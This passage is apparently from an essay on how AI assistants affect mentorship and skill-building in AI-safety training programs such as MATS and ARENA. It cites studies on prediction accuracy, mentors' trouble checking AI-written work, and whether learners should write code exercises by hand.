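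Models may already be useful for predicting which ideas will work. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy in the study by Wen and colleagues. At that accuracy, between three and four predictions carry as much information as one real outcome, and a learner could ask for hundreds. But everyone who learns from the same model may pick up the same bias, whereas human mentors at least have different biases. Predicting benchmark results also doesn't show that a model can judge which research makes AI safer.

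For now, it seems sensible for fellows to show an assistant their graphs and plans before each meeting and address the routine objections, so their mentor can spend the hour on the choices that remain.

### When mentors can't trust the work

AI can also make a mentor's job harder. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced open-source programmers, and read discussions on its mentors' mailing list. One mentor had chosen an applicant with a sound proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The same mentor estimated that reviewing work took perhaps 20–30% longer once a contributor disclosed using AI. Another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply.

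Mentors had to spend time checking when they would rather have been teaching, and one organisation left the program because it couldn't keep up. The mailing list may attract people with complaints, and Xing and colleagues didn't interview the newcomers. But alignment programs rely on similar evidence of what their fellows can do. A working experiment no longer shows that the fellow could have written it, and a good research plan may not show that they thought of it.

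Rules against using AI were hard to enforce because mentors could rarely prove whether AI had written the code. Requiring people to understand what they submit worked better. One mentor would ask "Why did you choose to do it this way" and how the contributor had checked it. The answers show whether the person understands the work, and explaining it helps them learn. A MATS mentor could ask these questions in a weekly meeting, where the fellow has to answer in person. Someone studying alone has no mentor to question them, but could try explaining their code aloud before moving on.

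### Whether to write the exercises by hand

There is a reasonable case for letting AI do many of ARENA's exercises. Coding scores had little relation to mentors' ratings at MATS. Someone who saves two weeks on the exercises could spend them on small projects of their own, which give practice at choosing what to work on. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search.

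The opposing argument is that people can recognise some mistakes only if they have made them. In the GPT-2 exercise, a model that can see later tokens appears to train extremely well. If an agent forgot to hide those tokens and reported an excellent result, someone who had once made the same mistake would be suspicious, but someone who had never written an attention head might accept it. Nanda uses AI heavily for research code, yet he tells beginners to attempt ARENA's exercises themselves and use the assistant only as a tutor. He also suggests rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the code.

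The second argument seems stronger for attention, training loops and probes, where a mistake can look like a discovery. It is much weaker for plotting or loading data. A learner could write the important functions alone, ask an assistant to explain anything still unclear, and have it write the rest of the code.

Limits on AI use may be hard to stick to. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. Self-learners can test their understanding by deleting a function a few days after writing it and rewriting it without help. ARENA could randomly assign bootcamp participants to write code by hand or with an agent, then give everyone the same debugging test. To detect a difference as large as the one in the Trio trial, ARENA would need about 29 people in each group, or slightly more than two of its current courses.
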